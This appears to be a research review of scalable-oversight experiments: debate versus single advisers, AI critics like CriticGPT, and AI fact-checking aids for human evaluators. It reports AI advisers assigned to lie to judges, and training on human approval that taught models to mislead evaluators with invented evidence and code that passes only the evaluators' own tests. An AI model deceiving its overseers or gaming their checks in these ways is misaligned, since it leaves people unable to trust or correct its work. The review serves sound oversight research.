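Debate experiments avoid the noise in expert ratings by using questions with known answers. Most compare judges who hear two advisers argue for opposite answers with judges who hear only one adviser. The one-adviser results indicate how far people defer when nobody contradicts the advice.

### What a judge scores by always agreeing

With a consultant who is wrong half the time, a judge with catch rate $h$ and false alarm rate $f$ has an accuracy of

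$$\frac{h + (1-f)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{h-f}{2}.$$

Always agreeing with the advice makes both rejection rates zero and always rejecting it makes both one, so either habit scores 50 per cent. Scoring higher requires rejecting wrong advice more often than right advice.

Zhang and colleagues point out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as this judge. The experimenters deliberately made the test harsher than everyday AI use by having the adviser lie half the time, to force the dishonesty that training on human approval might produce by accident.

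### Debates about stories the judge had not read

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited 19 people at New York University as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, and most of the others also had experience of competitive debate or formal argument. The questions were about short science-fiction stories. Debaters had read the story, while the judge saw only their arguments and the short quotations they chose. The software marked genuine quotations, so debaters could not pass off invented ones. An average debate revealed 3.5 per cent of the story to the judge.

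*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of question with AI debaters. The human judges were 21 lay people from a paid annotation service, and the study also tested AI judges. Both papers call the debaters "experts", meaning only that they had read the story.

| Judges | Advisers | Accuracy with one adviser | Accuracy with two |
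| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly skilled debaters (Michael and colleagues) | People | 74% | 84% |
| Mostly skilled debaters (Michael and colleagues) | GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |
| Lay people (Khan and colleagues) | GPT-4-Turbo | 78% | 88% |
| AI models (Khan and colleagues) | GPT-4-Turbo | 54% | 76% |

Without any adviser, Khan's lay judges were right 60 per cent of the time and the AI judges 48 per cent.

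A second adviser made no significant difference in Michael's experiment with GPT-4, largely because GPT-4 was bad at arguing for wrong answers. Judges rejected its wrong answers 87 per cent of the time but accepted its right answers only 74 per cent of the time, perhaps because an honest adviser cannot prove that it isn't hiding something.

Human consultants were better at lying, and the dishonest ones deceived the judges 40 per cent of the time, a catch rate of 60 per cent. Given the overall accuracy of 74 per cent, the judges must have rejected about 12 per cent of right answers. These rates are close to those of the imaginary overseer in the earlier table. At these rates, judges should act on their doubts only if the adviser is right less than about 83 per cent of the time.

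The judges who heard one human adviser were also overconfident. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. Someone who says 50 per cent straight away scores −1. Judges in human consultancies averaged −1.24, and those in human debates −0.89. The penalty accounts for most of the consultancy judges' shortfall from −1. But although they were right on three questions in four, they were so confident when wrong that even without the penalty they would have scored about the same as someone who said 50 per cent every time.

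In 52 per cent of the human consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence out of a dishonest adviser. In 46 per cent of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had overlooked helpful evidence. More skilled advisers should therefore make debate work better and consultancy work worse. Judges caused some of the debate errors themselves. In a quarter of the wrongly judged debates, they gave a verdict after one round, before either side could answer the other.

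### What happens as advisers become more persuasive

Khan and colleagues tested that prediction by making AI advisers more persuasive. The adviser wrote up to 16 versions of each argument, and another model, which wasn't told which answer was right, picked the version most likely to convince a judge. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, because the selection helped debaters arguing for the right answer more than those arguing for the wrong one.

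With a single adviser, stronger consultants made the judge less accurate because the selection helped consultants arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models already argued well for true answers, so they had more room to improve at arguing for false ones.

The judge in these tests was GPT-4-Turbo, so the results are limited evidence about people. The closest human evidence comes from Michael's study, where judges were right 80 per cent of the time with GPT-4 as consultant and 74 per cent with a more skilled human consultant, but this difference was not significant. People probably also become less accurate as a lone adviser becomes more persuasive, but neither study demonstrates this.

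Khan's human judges were exactly as accurate when they read a finished debate as when they could question the debaters after each round. Filtering verdicts by the judges' confidence was more useful. Judges who read finished debates were at least 75 per cent confident in their verdicts on 65 per cent of the questions, and 94 per cent of those verdicts were right.

Most of this success may depend on the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without them a dishonest debater could make up a different story, and the judge could not find out. Much of an AI's knowledge of medicine or law has no single source text that a judge could quote.

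In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions with images to test whether debate helps when nothing is hidden from the judge. All their judges were AI models weaker than the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task when the consultant was assigned its answer. But when the judge could see all the material, debate did not reliably beat the judge answering alone. Much of debate's advantage in the story experiments may therefore have come from debaters finding the right passage, which would help an expert less if they can read the whole file.

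### Answer if you know, otherwise defer

In an early study, Bowman and colleagues let people chat with a language model while answering hard multiple-choice questions. The pairs did better than either the people or the model alone, which seemed to show that people need no second adviser. The researchers suggested that cross-examining the model had helped.

Recchia and colleagues re-analysed the transcripts and found a simpler possible explanation. On MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, participants who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, while those who answered incorrectly had sent 5.6. Accuracy was highest when participants sent none. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model. This is what we would expect if participants answered the questions they knew and trusted the AI's answer on the rest.

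A person who answers the questions they know and copies the AI on the rest can outscore both the AI and their own unaided result without any oversight. Suppose they know the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions and would score about 55 alone by guessing the rest. The AI gets 70 right and is equally accurate on the questions the person knows and those they don't. By copying the AI on the other 60, the person scores 40 + 42 = 82, without examining an argument or noticing an AI error on any question they couldn't already answer. If the AI also knows those 40 answers, the pair scores exactly what the AI scores alone.

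The re-analysis can't prove that people did this, because hard questions lead to longer conversations and more mistakes whatever strategy people use. But the pattern was absent from Bowman's other task, in which people answered questions about stories too long to read in the five minutes allowed. They rarely knew those answers beforehand, so the strategy would have helped little.

### Seeing arguments for both answers

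Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which prior knowledge would help little. They asked each of 192 online participants four questions, one each about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language with a strict grammar. Each question had two possible answers, and participants could ask GPT-3.5 about it for as long as they liked. They chose the questions so that GPT-3.5's own answers were right on exactly three of the four questions each participant saw.

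Participants answered about 55 per cent of questions correctly before talking to the AI and 71 per cent afterwards. That was significantly worse than the AI's own 75 per cent, so they would have done better to agree with it every time. Each person had one question on which the AI was wrong, which gave 192 chances to catch an error. Recchia and colleagues report in their longer account that people got 72 of these questions right. In 20 of the 72, the AI had given the right answer in conversation. In 40, about a fifth of the 192, the participant had exposed the error through questioning, either by catching the AI in a contradiction or by piecing the answer together from several replies.

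The overall numbers imply that participants also rejected about 18 per cent of the AI's right answers. They were roughly twice as likely to reject a wrong answer (37.5 per cent) as a right one, but because the AI was right three times in four, they would have needed to be more than three times as likely for their doubts to improve accuracy.

Half the participants first read an AI-written argument for each answer. They scored 73 per cent and the others scored 69 per cent, but the difference was not significant. Reading the arguments reduced deference. After the conversation, those who had read them roughly tripled the odds they gave to the AI's answer, while the others multiplied theirs by about five. In an exploratory analysis, the readers also did better than the others on the questions the AI got wrong.

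The probabilities they gave were less accurate overall than those of the other group, so it would be wrong to conclude that they had become better judges. Two-sided arguments may have made them doubt the AI without much helping them see when the doubt was justified. The chance of a £6 bonus for good questioning made no difference.

### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

People in that experiment could consult only the AI. In their main study, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 British freelancers internet access and more time. Each worked through 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, they estimated the probability of each answer, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, and estimated again. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using generative AI, and gave a final estimate. The instructions said that the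 AI was right most of the time but not always, and it was wrong on 12 of the 48 questions.

After this work, participants were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the AI. On average, their confidence in the AI's answer rose when they read it and again after the research, even on the 12 questions where the AI was wrong.

One participant explained that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". This reasoning has some merit, because if research sometimes exposes a wrong answer, failing to find a problem is some evidence that the answer is right. But in that case some participants would find the problem, and their loss of confidence should outweigh the small gains among the rest. Ideal reasoners would therefore have become less confident in wrong answers on average.

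Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, because participants seem to have counted any support for the AI's claims as support for its conclusion. The web may also have been a poor check, since GPT-4 learned from much of the same material and misleading pages could have misled both it and the participants. The study had no group that waited 20 minutes without doing research, so it can't show how much the research contributed. Participants moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones, so their judgement had some value.

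Half of them also got a list of six research questions from GPT-4 to help them check its answer. They scored 73 per cent, no better than the control group. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, specialists judged only 39 per cent of the suggested questions likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. An AI probably won't suggest good questions for checking an answer if it hasn't detected the error in it.

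Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test in which people using an oversight method had beaten an advanced AI that chose its own answer. However, they did not test full debate, and their participants were lay people working on difficult specialist questions.

### Judges who had already made up their minds

The judges in the story experiments had no opinion before the debate began, because they had not read the story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject on which people had strong views, COVID-19. Some of their judges held mainstream beliefs about it and others were sceptical. The claims they assessed, 121 in total, came from a collection that specialists had checked against scientific papers.

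Debate improved accuracy by 4 to 10 per cent compared with a single adviser. The improvement was up to 15.2 per cent for judges with mainstream beliefs but only 4.7 per cent for sceptics, who most needed to change their minds.

The largest recent experiment is by Carro and colleagues, who recruited 507 lay people online and had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific and technological developments. They selected participants so that about half started with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Each person chose between two statements, read one debate or questioned one consultant, and then chose again.

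Accuracy rose significantly after a debate, from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. After consultancy it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, while people's confidence increased.

The debate result is less impressive than it looks because participants chose between two statements, so guessing would score 50 per cent on average. If debate had merely confused everyone into guessing, accuracy would still have risen from 41 to 50 per cent, about half the observed gain. The consultancy group started at 51 per cent, so guessing could not have raised its score. The groups' final scores differ by nine points, which could easily be chance with roughly 80 to 90 people in each group. The experiment is good evidence that debate can shift false beliefs, but weaker evidence that two advisers are better than one.

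Carro and colleagues also tested whether people had learned about the topic or only which statement to pick. Another group read a debate on one statement and then answered a related question about the same topic. This group scored 58.4 per cent, almost the same as the main debate group but not significantly better than guessing.

### Votes and discussions among judges

The best human results in Carro's experiment came from combining judges' votes. Majority votes were right 62.5 per cent of the time after the debate, and votes weighted by each judge's stated confidence were right 65.3 per cent of the time, up from 45.8 per cent before the debate.

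Voting accounts for little of that increase of nearly 20 points. Carro and colleagues calculated the votes from judgements they had already collected. Individual judges in that pool were right 61.3 per cent of the time after a debate, so confidence weighting added about four points. That is roughly what the jury theorem predicts for small groups, since three independent judges with that accuracy would reach about 67 per cent by majority vote.

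Weighting verdicts by confidence works only if confident judges are more often right. They were after a debate, when verdicts given with at least 75 per cent confidence were right 74 per cent of the time. The same weighting could do harm after consultancy, which made people more confident without making them more accurate.

Discussing the debate in small groups did not make people more accurate. They were right 63.0 per cent of the time before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it.

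Tests with AI judges suggest a reason. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority abandoned a right answer during discussion 16.5 per cent of the time and corrected a wrong one 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels that mixed different models with different assigned personalities, these rates were 11.1 and 27.8 per cent respectively. Discussion raised the mixed panels' accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent but did not change that of the identical panels. This supports the argument for diverse juries, though the experimenters varied the models and the personalities together, so either could be responsible. Nobody has yet compared mixed and uniform panels of human judges in this setting.

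Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. Among judges assigned no beliefs beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and these models probably knew most of the facts already.

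### When a critic helps an AI judge

A fairer comparison lets the AI argue for the answer it believes, then tests whether adding a critic improves the results. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) made this comparison in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One AI proposed a solution, a critic chose whether to agree or disagree with it, and a weaker AI judged whether the solution was right. Neither the proposer nor the critic had to defend a position it thought was false.

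A judge that always agrees can score high accuracy in this design too, so Elasky and colleagues used a different measure, macro-F1. The F1 score for wrong solutions combines the share of the judge's "wrong" verdicts that are justified with the share of wrong solutions the judge catches. Macro-F1 averages this with the same score for right solutions. In one pairing, Claude Opus 4.5 judged a lone Opus 4.6 proposer and agreed with it every time. The judge's accuracy was 60.8 per cent, but its macro-F1 was only 0.378 because it scored zero on wrong solutions.

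The critic raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of the five pairings and had no effect in the other two. Most of the gain came from judges endorsing wrong solutions less often. They rejected correct ones about as often as before.

In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge. Those judges also checked solutions much less often once a critic had spoken, and treated its opinion as testimony to summarise. A judge can therefore end up deferring to the second adviser.

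It is hard to know from only five pairings which condition matters most. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues add a set of mathematics problems and describe the condition as a minimum level of ability in the judge. This resembles Irving and Askell's suspicion that debate works only above some threshold, but the judges in this study were AI models, so the results don't show where the threshold would be for people.

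Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. AI judges seem to benefit more from an independent objection than from the two sides' argument about it. Rebuttals could still matter in training, which Elasky and colleagues did not study. Arnesen, Rein and Michael found in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) that training AIs to win debates made an AI judge more accurate, while training consultants to persuade did not.

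A less combative format may suit weaker judges better. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AIs work through their disagreement step by step and the judge assesses the result. The weakest AI judge did 6.3 per cent better with this format than with debate, but two stronger judges did 3.7 and 2.8 per cent worse. The stronger judges apparently got useful information from the conflict. If the AIs agree on a wrong answer, the judge also hears only one recommendation and no opposing argument, as with a single adviser.

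An honest and capable opponent can still fail. *Debate update* (Beth Barnes, 2020) reports that in experiments with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. In a calculation with 200 plausible steps, for example, the opponent may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to say which step is wrong. The judge must then weigh a detailed argument against a bare denial. An expert judge would face the same problem unless they could find the error themselves.

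Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*, examine debates in which the two sides may argue as they like. Experimenters usually restrict at least the length of the arguments. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, limits of up to 150 words stopped critics from exploiting the judge, but explaining a subtle error can take more words than that.

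### What remains unknown about expert judges

None of these experiments tested specialists judging work in their own field. Michael's judges were mostly skilled debaters, but they had no special knowledge of the stories. Khan, Recchia and Carro used laypeople, and Rahman chose judges for their beliefs about COVID-19. The experiments by Elasky and the 2024 study by Kenton and Siegel used only AI judges.

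Skill in argument doesn't seem to replace knowledge of the subject. Michael's debaters knew that their single adviser would lie half the time, but human liars still deceived them in 40 per cent of cases. With a single AI adviser, they scored 80 per cent and Khan's lay judges scored 78 per cent, though the comparison is rough because the AIs differed.

The main study by Recchia and colleagues contains the only direct hint about expertise. Some of the freelancers reported legal or medical experience, which had no significant effect on their estimates. But the analysis pooled all 48 questions, including those on Lojban, where legal experience would not help, so it could easily have missed a lawyer's advantage on questions of law.

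A second adviser might help experts either more or less than it helps lay people. Experts already have much of the information that a debate would supply, and they may hold a mistaken view more firmly, both of which should reduce the benefit. But a critic's objection is useful only to someone who can check it, and a cardiologist can check a claim about a heart scan that a lay judge would have to take on trust.

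To settle this, researchers would need to give specialists current problems from their own field and an AI that argues for the answer it believes. Some specialists would see only the AI's answer, and others would also hear a critic. Both groups would have to do better than someone who always agreed with the AI. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael names long reports on public policy or scientific experiments as examples of work that people will struggle to evaluate. Such reports would be a better test than two-option questions, but someone would first have to establish which parts were wrong.

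## AI critics and fact-checking aids for human evaluators

An overseer can ask an AI critic to list the faults in an AI's work, which provides objections without setting up a debate. The list may lead the overseer to check things they would otherwise have skipped, or the overseer may defer to the critic as they might have deferred to the first AI.

### How critics learn to find faults

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained an early critic at OpenAI to imitate critiques written by paid labellers. The labellers read AI-written summaries of stories and articles and wrote down what was wrong with the summaries. In one of the paper's examples, a summary described a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the model's critique pointed out that the setting was a video game.

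In a test of the critic, labellers had to find as many faults in a summary as they could. Some worked alone, and others saw up to eight AI critiques, sorted by the model's own estimate of how helpful each was. These labellers could adopt a critique by clicking a button and then edit it, but they edited only 15 per cent of the critiques they adopted.

Labellers with the critic reported about 50 per cent more faults. That doesn't prove they checked better, because they could have accepted any criticism that sounded plausible. Saunders and colleagues therefore also used summaries in which the writer had deliberately hidden a flaw. Labellers found the hidden flaw 27 per cent of the time alone and 45 per cent of the time with the critic.

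The writers of these summaries judged 71 per cent of the aided labellers' critiques valid, compared with 73 per cent for unaided labellers, so the critic did not make people much less selective. Aided labellers did submit more invalid critiques, roughly 0.39 per summary instead of 0.23, because they submitted more critiques altogether. They also caught more of the hidden flaws, which was a real gain, but they still missed over half of them even with no time limit.

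The study did not rely on the labellers having any special expertise, and the critic was trained on critiques by the same pool of people. The critic may mostly have pointed out faults the labellers could have found themselves. Scalable oversight needs critics that also find faults the overseer would have missed.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tried to build such a critic for code. Their critic, CriticGPT, learned from human feedback, but people can't reward a critic for finding a bug they don't know about. For most of the training data, contractors therefore inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and recorded their changes. They were asked to use bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing where the bug was, and the researchers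 used these rankings to train CriticGPT.

In one example, ChatGPT had to write a program that opens files only from a folder called "safedir". Its program checked whether the file's path began with that name, so it would also have opened files in a folder called "safedir-private". CriticGPT caught this security hole. It also flagged that the program opened files only for reading, and overstated how serious this was.

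### What a person adds to the critic

The contractors, who came from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers, reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They typically spent about 50 minutes reviewing a piece of code, and could run it and look things up. CriticGPT still caught far more of the inserted bugs than they did. McAleese and colleagues attributed this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, but also to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries and the difficulty of some bugs.

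The researchers then gave some contractors CriticGPT's comments as a draft to edit. Contractors often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often added their own. Their edited critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints, though still more than critiques people wrote alone. The contractors were evidently checking CriticGPT's claims, but they were better at rejecting bad objections than at finding problems it had missed. Similarly, the experienced radiologists handled false alarms better than cancers the AI had not marked.

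OpenAI announced in *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) that people with CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This figure is how often other contractors, comparing critiques of code with a known bug without knowing who had written them, preferred the aided reviewer's critique to the unaided reviewer's (60.4 per cent of comparisons). They preferred CriticGPT's own critique to the unaided reviewer's in 62.8 per cent. The difference is small enough to be chance, so a reviewer who submitted CriticGPT's critique unedited would have done about as well as one who edited it. The only measurable benefit of editing over simply deferring to the critic was the removal of some false objections.

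McAleese and colleagues found that AI critiques of code with more claims caught more bugs but also invented more. Their search method lets developers adjust this trade-off by choosing a critique's length, but they don't know which length would produce the best training data. Nearly all the code in their main tests contained a known bug, so the tests can't establish how often a critic would lead a reviewer to reject good code. When most code is good, the harm from such mistakes could outweigh the benefit of catching bugs.

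Another CriticGPT result could reflect good checking or more deference. The researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that one contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, reviewers saw the answer alongside the critique, and in 24 per cent of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6 per cent got a similarly low rating. CriticGPT probably did find real faults, and the answers it flagged were more likely to have them. But no independent test established that its objections were right, and some reviewers may have marked an answer down out of deference to a confident critique.

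McAleese and colleagues report a smaller experiment in an appendix, this time on a task with a right answer. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem, only one of which passed all the tests, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. Critiques of both solutions did not significantly help them. The researchers suspect that the critic was too weak, because they had needed many attempts by ChatGPT to get a correct solution but gave the critic only one attempt to find the flaw in the wrong one. A current critic would presumably do much better. Still, critics that had helped people list faults did not help them pick the right solution, which is closer to an overseer's real job.

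One proposal for an unreliable critic is to critique its criticism. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reports that this worked in experiments with people. It suggests that each further level of critique shifts attention from specific details to general principles, which are easier to judge. That could be a disadvantage for code, where the flaw may be a specific detail, as in the "safedir" program.

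### Errors that survive approval training

Critics would be most useful against errors that people have become bad at noticing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval produces such errors by comparing how people judged an AI's answers before and after the training.

The reading task involved 35 native English speakers recruited through the freelance site Upwork, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. They had three minutes to judge an AI's answer to a question about a long passage, which they could consult. The programming task involved ten students of computer science or electronic engineering with experience in Python. They had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it and write their own tests. Both groups were capable evaluators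 working under time pressure, but they were not senior professionals.

The researchers trained the reading AI in two ways, using either a reward model that had learned from human judgements of similar arguments or one that had learned from the general preferences of chatbot users. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for code, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated the evaluators, who typically wrote two or three simple tests.

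| Task and training signal | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The programmers' catch rate fell from about 70 to 52 per cent. Training hardly made the AIs more accurate. The rates in the table cover only questions that the AI got wrong both before and after training, so easier questions can't explain the difference. In the first reading set-up, 58.5 per cent of the evaluators' verdicts on the trained AI were wrong, which is worse than guessing at random.

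The evaluators worked about as hard when judging the trained AI. Readers used their full three minutes either way, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained AI's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But after training, the reading AI's invented evidence was more convincing and its arguments were consistent, whereas before it had sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other. The trained programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, the kind of check the AI had learned to pass. One trained program passed every test its evaluator wrote, but only 27 per cent of the full set. The untrained AI's program passed 58 per cent of the full set, but the evaluator's first test revealed a fault.

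These people were checking, but training the AI had made their checks less useful. This is judge hacking, and reminding them to try harder would not have fixed it.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a serious objection to Wen's study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They inspected the code and found that the training software had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the reading questions had become unanswerable. The reward model never saw the story. An AI in this position can't learn to be right, so it can raise its score only by sounding convincing. The study's first author replied that the judges in Khan's debate experiments had not read the stories either, but those judges had other help, such as verified quotations.

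Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for one of the reading set-ups, using full stories and a newer model that had room to reason before answering. The model's accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. They had a limited computing budget and did not repeat the tests with people or the programming experiment, in which the software had cut off about a third of the problems.

I think the objection succeeds against the claim that ordinary approval training has effects this large, but it weakens the finding about people less. Evaluators who had the passage accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers from an AI that had learned to give convincing answers without being able to find the correct ones. An advanced AI could be in a similar position on questions beyond both its own ability and its overseer's.

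### Sending people the cases the AI is unsure about

An overseer with limited time could concentrate on outputs that are more likely to be wrong. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried this at Google DeepMind with a fact-checking task. They asked crowdworkers from Prolific to judge whether sentences from the chatbot Gemini's replies to users were accurate. Trained fact-checkers had already established the correct labels for all 1,918 sentences. The researchers had screened the crowdworkers for general competence but not for skill at checking facts.

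An AI fact-checker rated the same sentences. It split each one into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained whether they supported each claim, and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict as its rating. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave that verdict. For example, if 24 of 40 usable runs returned "accurate", it would rate the sentence accurate with 60 per cent confidence.

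The AI was right 87.7 per cent of the time and individual crowdworkers 75.1 per cent. Taking a majority vote among the crowdworkers raised their accuracy to 80.6 per cent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 per cent or lower, the AI was right only 60.5 per cent of the time and the crowdworkers' majority 71.3 per cent. Using the people's verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest gave 89.3 per cent overall, better than either alone. The gain in percentage points is the share of sentences that went to people multiplied by their advantage on them:

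$$\frac{280}{1{,}918} \times (71.3 - 60.5) \approx 1.6$$

This is a sensible way to use people who are worse than the AI on average, because it finds the cases where they are better. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they picked the 62 per cent threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new sentences.

A larger problem is that nobody checks the sentences the AI is confident about. Its overall accuracy implies about 236 errors, of which about 125 were among the 1,638 sentences that no person checked. Human checkers, however skilled, therefore had no chance to catch over half of its errors. This may be acceptable for a chatbot's factual slips, but if an AI might be misleading its overseers, it would be unwise to let its own confidence decide what they check.

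### Showing the verdict or only the evidence

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI's work could help people with the doubtful sentences. They used ten separate groups of about 72 crowdworkers each. Nine groups each saw a different display of the AI's work, and the tenth got no help. Some displays showed the AI's verdict, reasoning, confidence or a combination of these. The evidence-only display showed the search results and the quotations the AI had selected, with no conclusion. The table compares three of the ten groups on the 280 doubtful sentences.

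| What the crowdworkers saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Accuracy overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The figure of 45 per cent follows from the other two in its row and the AI's accuracy of 60.5 per cent.)

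Showing people the AI's verdict helped most when it was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. On the AI's errors, people did significantly worse than those with no help if they saw the verdict with evidence and reasoning, with reasoning and the AI's confidence, or with confidence alone. Showing just the evidence was the only approach that helped when the AI was right without making people do worse when it was wrong. Showing two opposing AI arguments didn't cause over-reliance either, but it didn't help.

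Every display carried a warning that the information could be misleading. In a further test, Jain and colleagues offered to double the crowdworkers' hourly pay if they were accurate enough. Those who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning still did significantly worse on the cases the AI got wrong than unaided people with the same offer.

The case for showing only evidence is less certain than it looks in the table. Showing only evidence was significantly better overall than no help ($p = 0.023$), but with nine displays tested, a result like that could occur by chance. The overall difference between 73.3 and 69.8 per cent was not significant. The evidence for over-reliance on verdicts is much stronger ($p < 0.001$ for the display in the table).

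The figures also suggest that showing the verdict is rarely the best option. If people's accuracy with each display stayed as it is in the table while the AI got better at the doubtful sentences, the full display would be the most accurate option only while the AI was right between about 74 and 76 per cent of the time. Below that range, developers would do better to show only the evidence. Above it, accepting the AI's verdict without asking anyone would be more accurate than either display.

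### The same claim in both displays

Jain and colleagues illustrate the full display with an example about vitamin C in strawberries. The AI quoted a scientific article that put the vitamin C in fresh strawberries at 5 to 50 milligrams per 100 grams, a US government database that put it at 58.8 milligrams, and a health page that gave an adult's daily need as 40 milligrams. The AI reasoned that 58.8 is more than 40, concluded that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C, and reported 95 per cent confidence.

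That conclusion is fair. But the same reasoning would also lead the AI to call it accurate to say that 100 grams of strawberries always cover an adult's daily need, which is false because some strawberries contain only an eighth of what an adult needs.

In the full display, the crowdworker would first read that 100 grams provide 58.8 milligrams and adults need 40, then see the verdict "accurate" and the confidence score. The quotations come further down, when the question already seems settled. The crowdworker could still notice the range of 5 to 50, but would have to look for a reason to doubt the answer.

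With the evidence-only display, they would see the same quotations but no answer. They would have to compare the numbers themselves to reach a verdict. The first quotation contains the range that refutes the claim, so they would not need to know anything about nutrition.

This protection depends on the AI including that quotation, because the AI still chooses what the overseer reads even when the display shows only evidence. The software guaranteed that quotations were genuine, but not that they were representative. If the AI had selected only the other two, both displays would have misled the reader. Wen's trained AI sometimes selected real passages that supported a wrong answer, and Recchia's freelancers became more confident in wrong answers after searching the web themselves.

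### What happens as evaluators become more skilled

Jain and colleagues next gave the evidence-only display to crowdworkers from all the earlier rounds. Their majority votes were right on 84.5 per cent of the doubtful sentences, which raised the combined system's accuracy to 91.3 per cent. This is the study's headline result, but much of the gain may have come from practice. Individual crowdworkers in this round were right on 75.1 per cent of the doubtful sentences, while experienced crowdworkers with no help scored 74.1 per cent in a later round.

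The evidence made no significant difference to accuracy in that later round. Showing everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy from 74.1 to 70.0 per cent. Because people had become better at the task, the AI's searches could help them less, and adopting its conclusions could do more harm. If the same holds for experts, a fact-checking aid designed for novices could make them less accurate. But practised crowdworkers are much less expert than specialists, and the AI was much less accurate than the crowdworkers on these sentences. If an AI outperformed experts even where it was unsure, they would have little to contribute by this method.

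*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that AI suggestions also anchored crowdworkers when they labelled texts on subjective questions, but left open whether specialists would resist this better. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) provides some evidence from 12 people in Taiwan with degrees and teaching experience. These raters scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had told them to verify the AI's scores but did not mention that 26 of those scores contained planted errors of at least two points.

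The raters disagreed with 44 per cent of the planted errors and 10 per cent of the sound scores. At those rates, acting on their disagreements would improve accuracy if the AI was right less than about 81 per cent of the time. They caught 55 per cent of four-point errors but only 29 per cent of two-point errors.

Raters who missed an error usually did not adopt it. When the AI's score was a planted error, the raters revised only 21 per cent of their own scores, and only 17 per cent of those revisions moved towards the wrong score. That is under 4 per cent of the scores that a planted error could have influenced. Writing down their own scores first probably helped the raters avoid adopting the errors, although the Greenfields analysts often abandoned their first choice when an agent argued against it. The AI in this study gave its reasons once and did not argue back.

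Raters with teaching experience also didn't know every subject. One video placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. The AI detected the error, but all 12 raters had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they didn't know enough to judge it.

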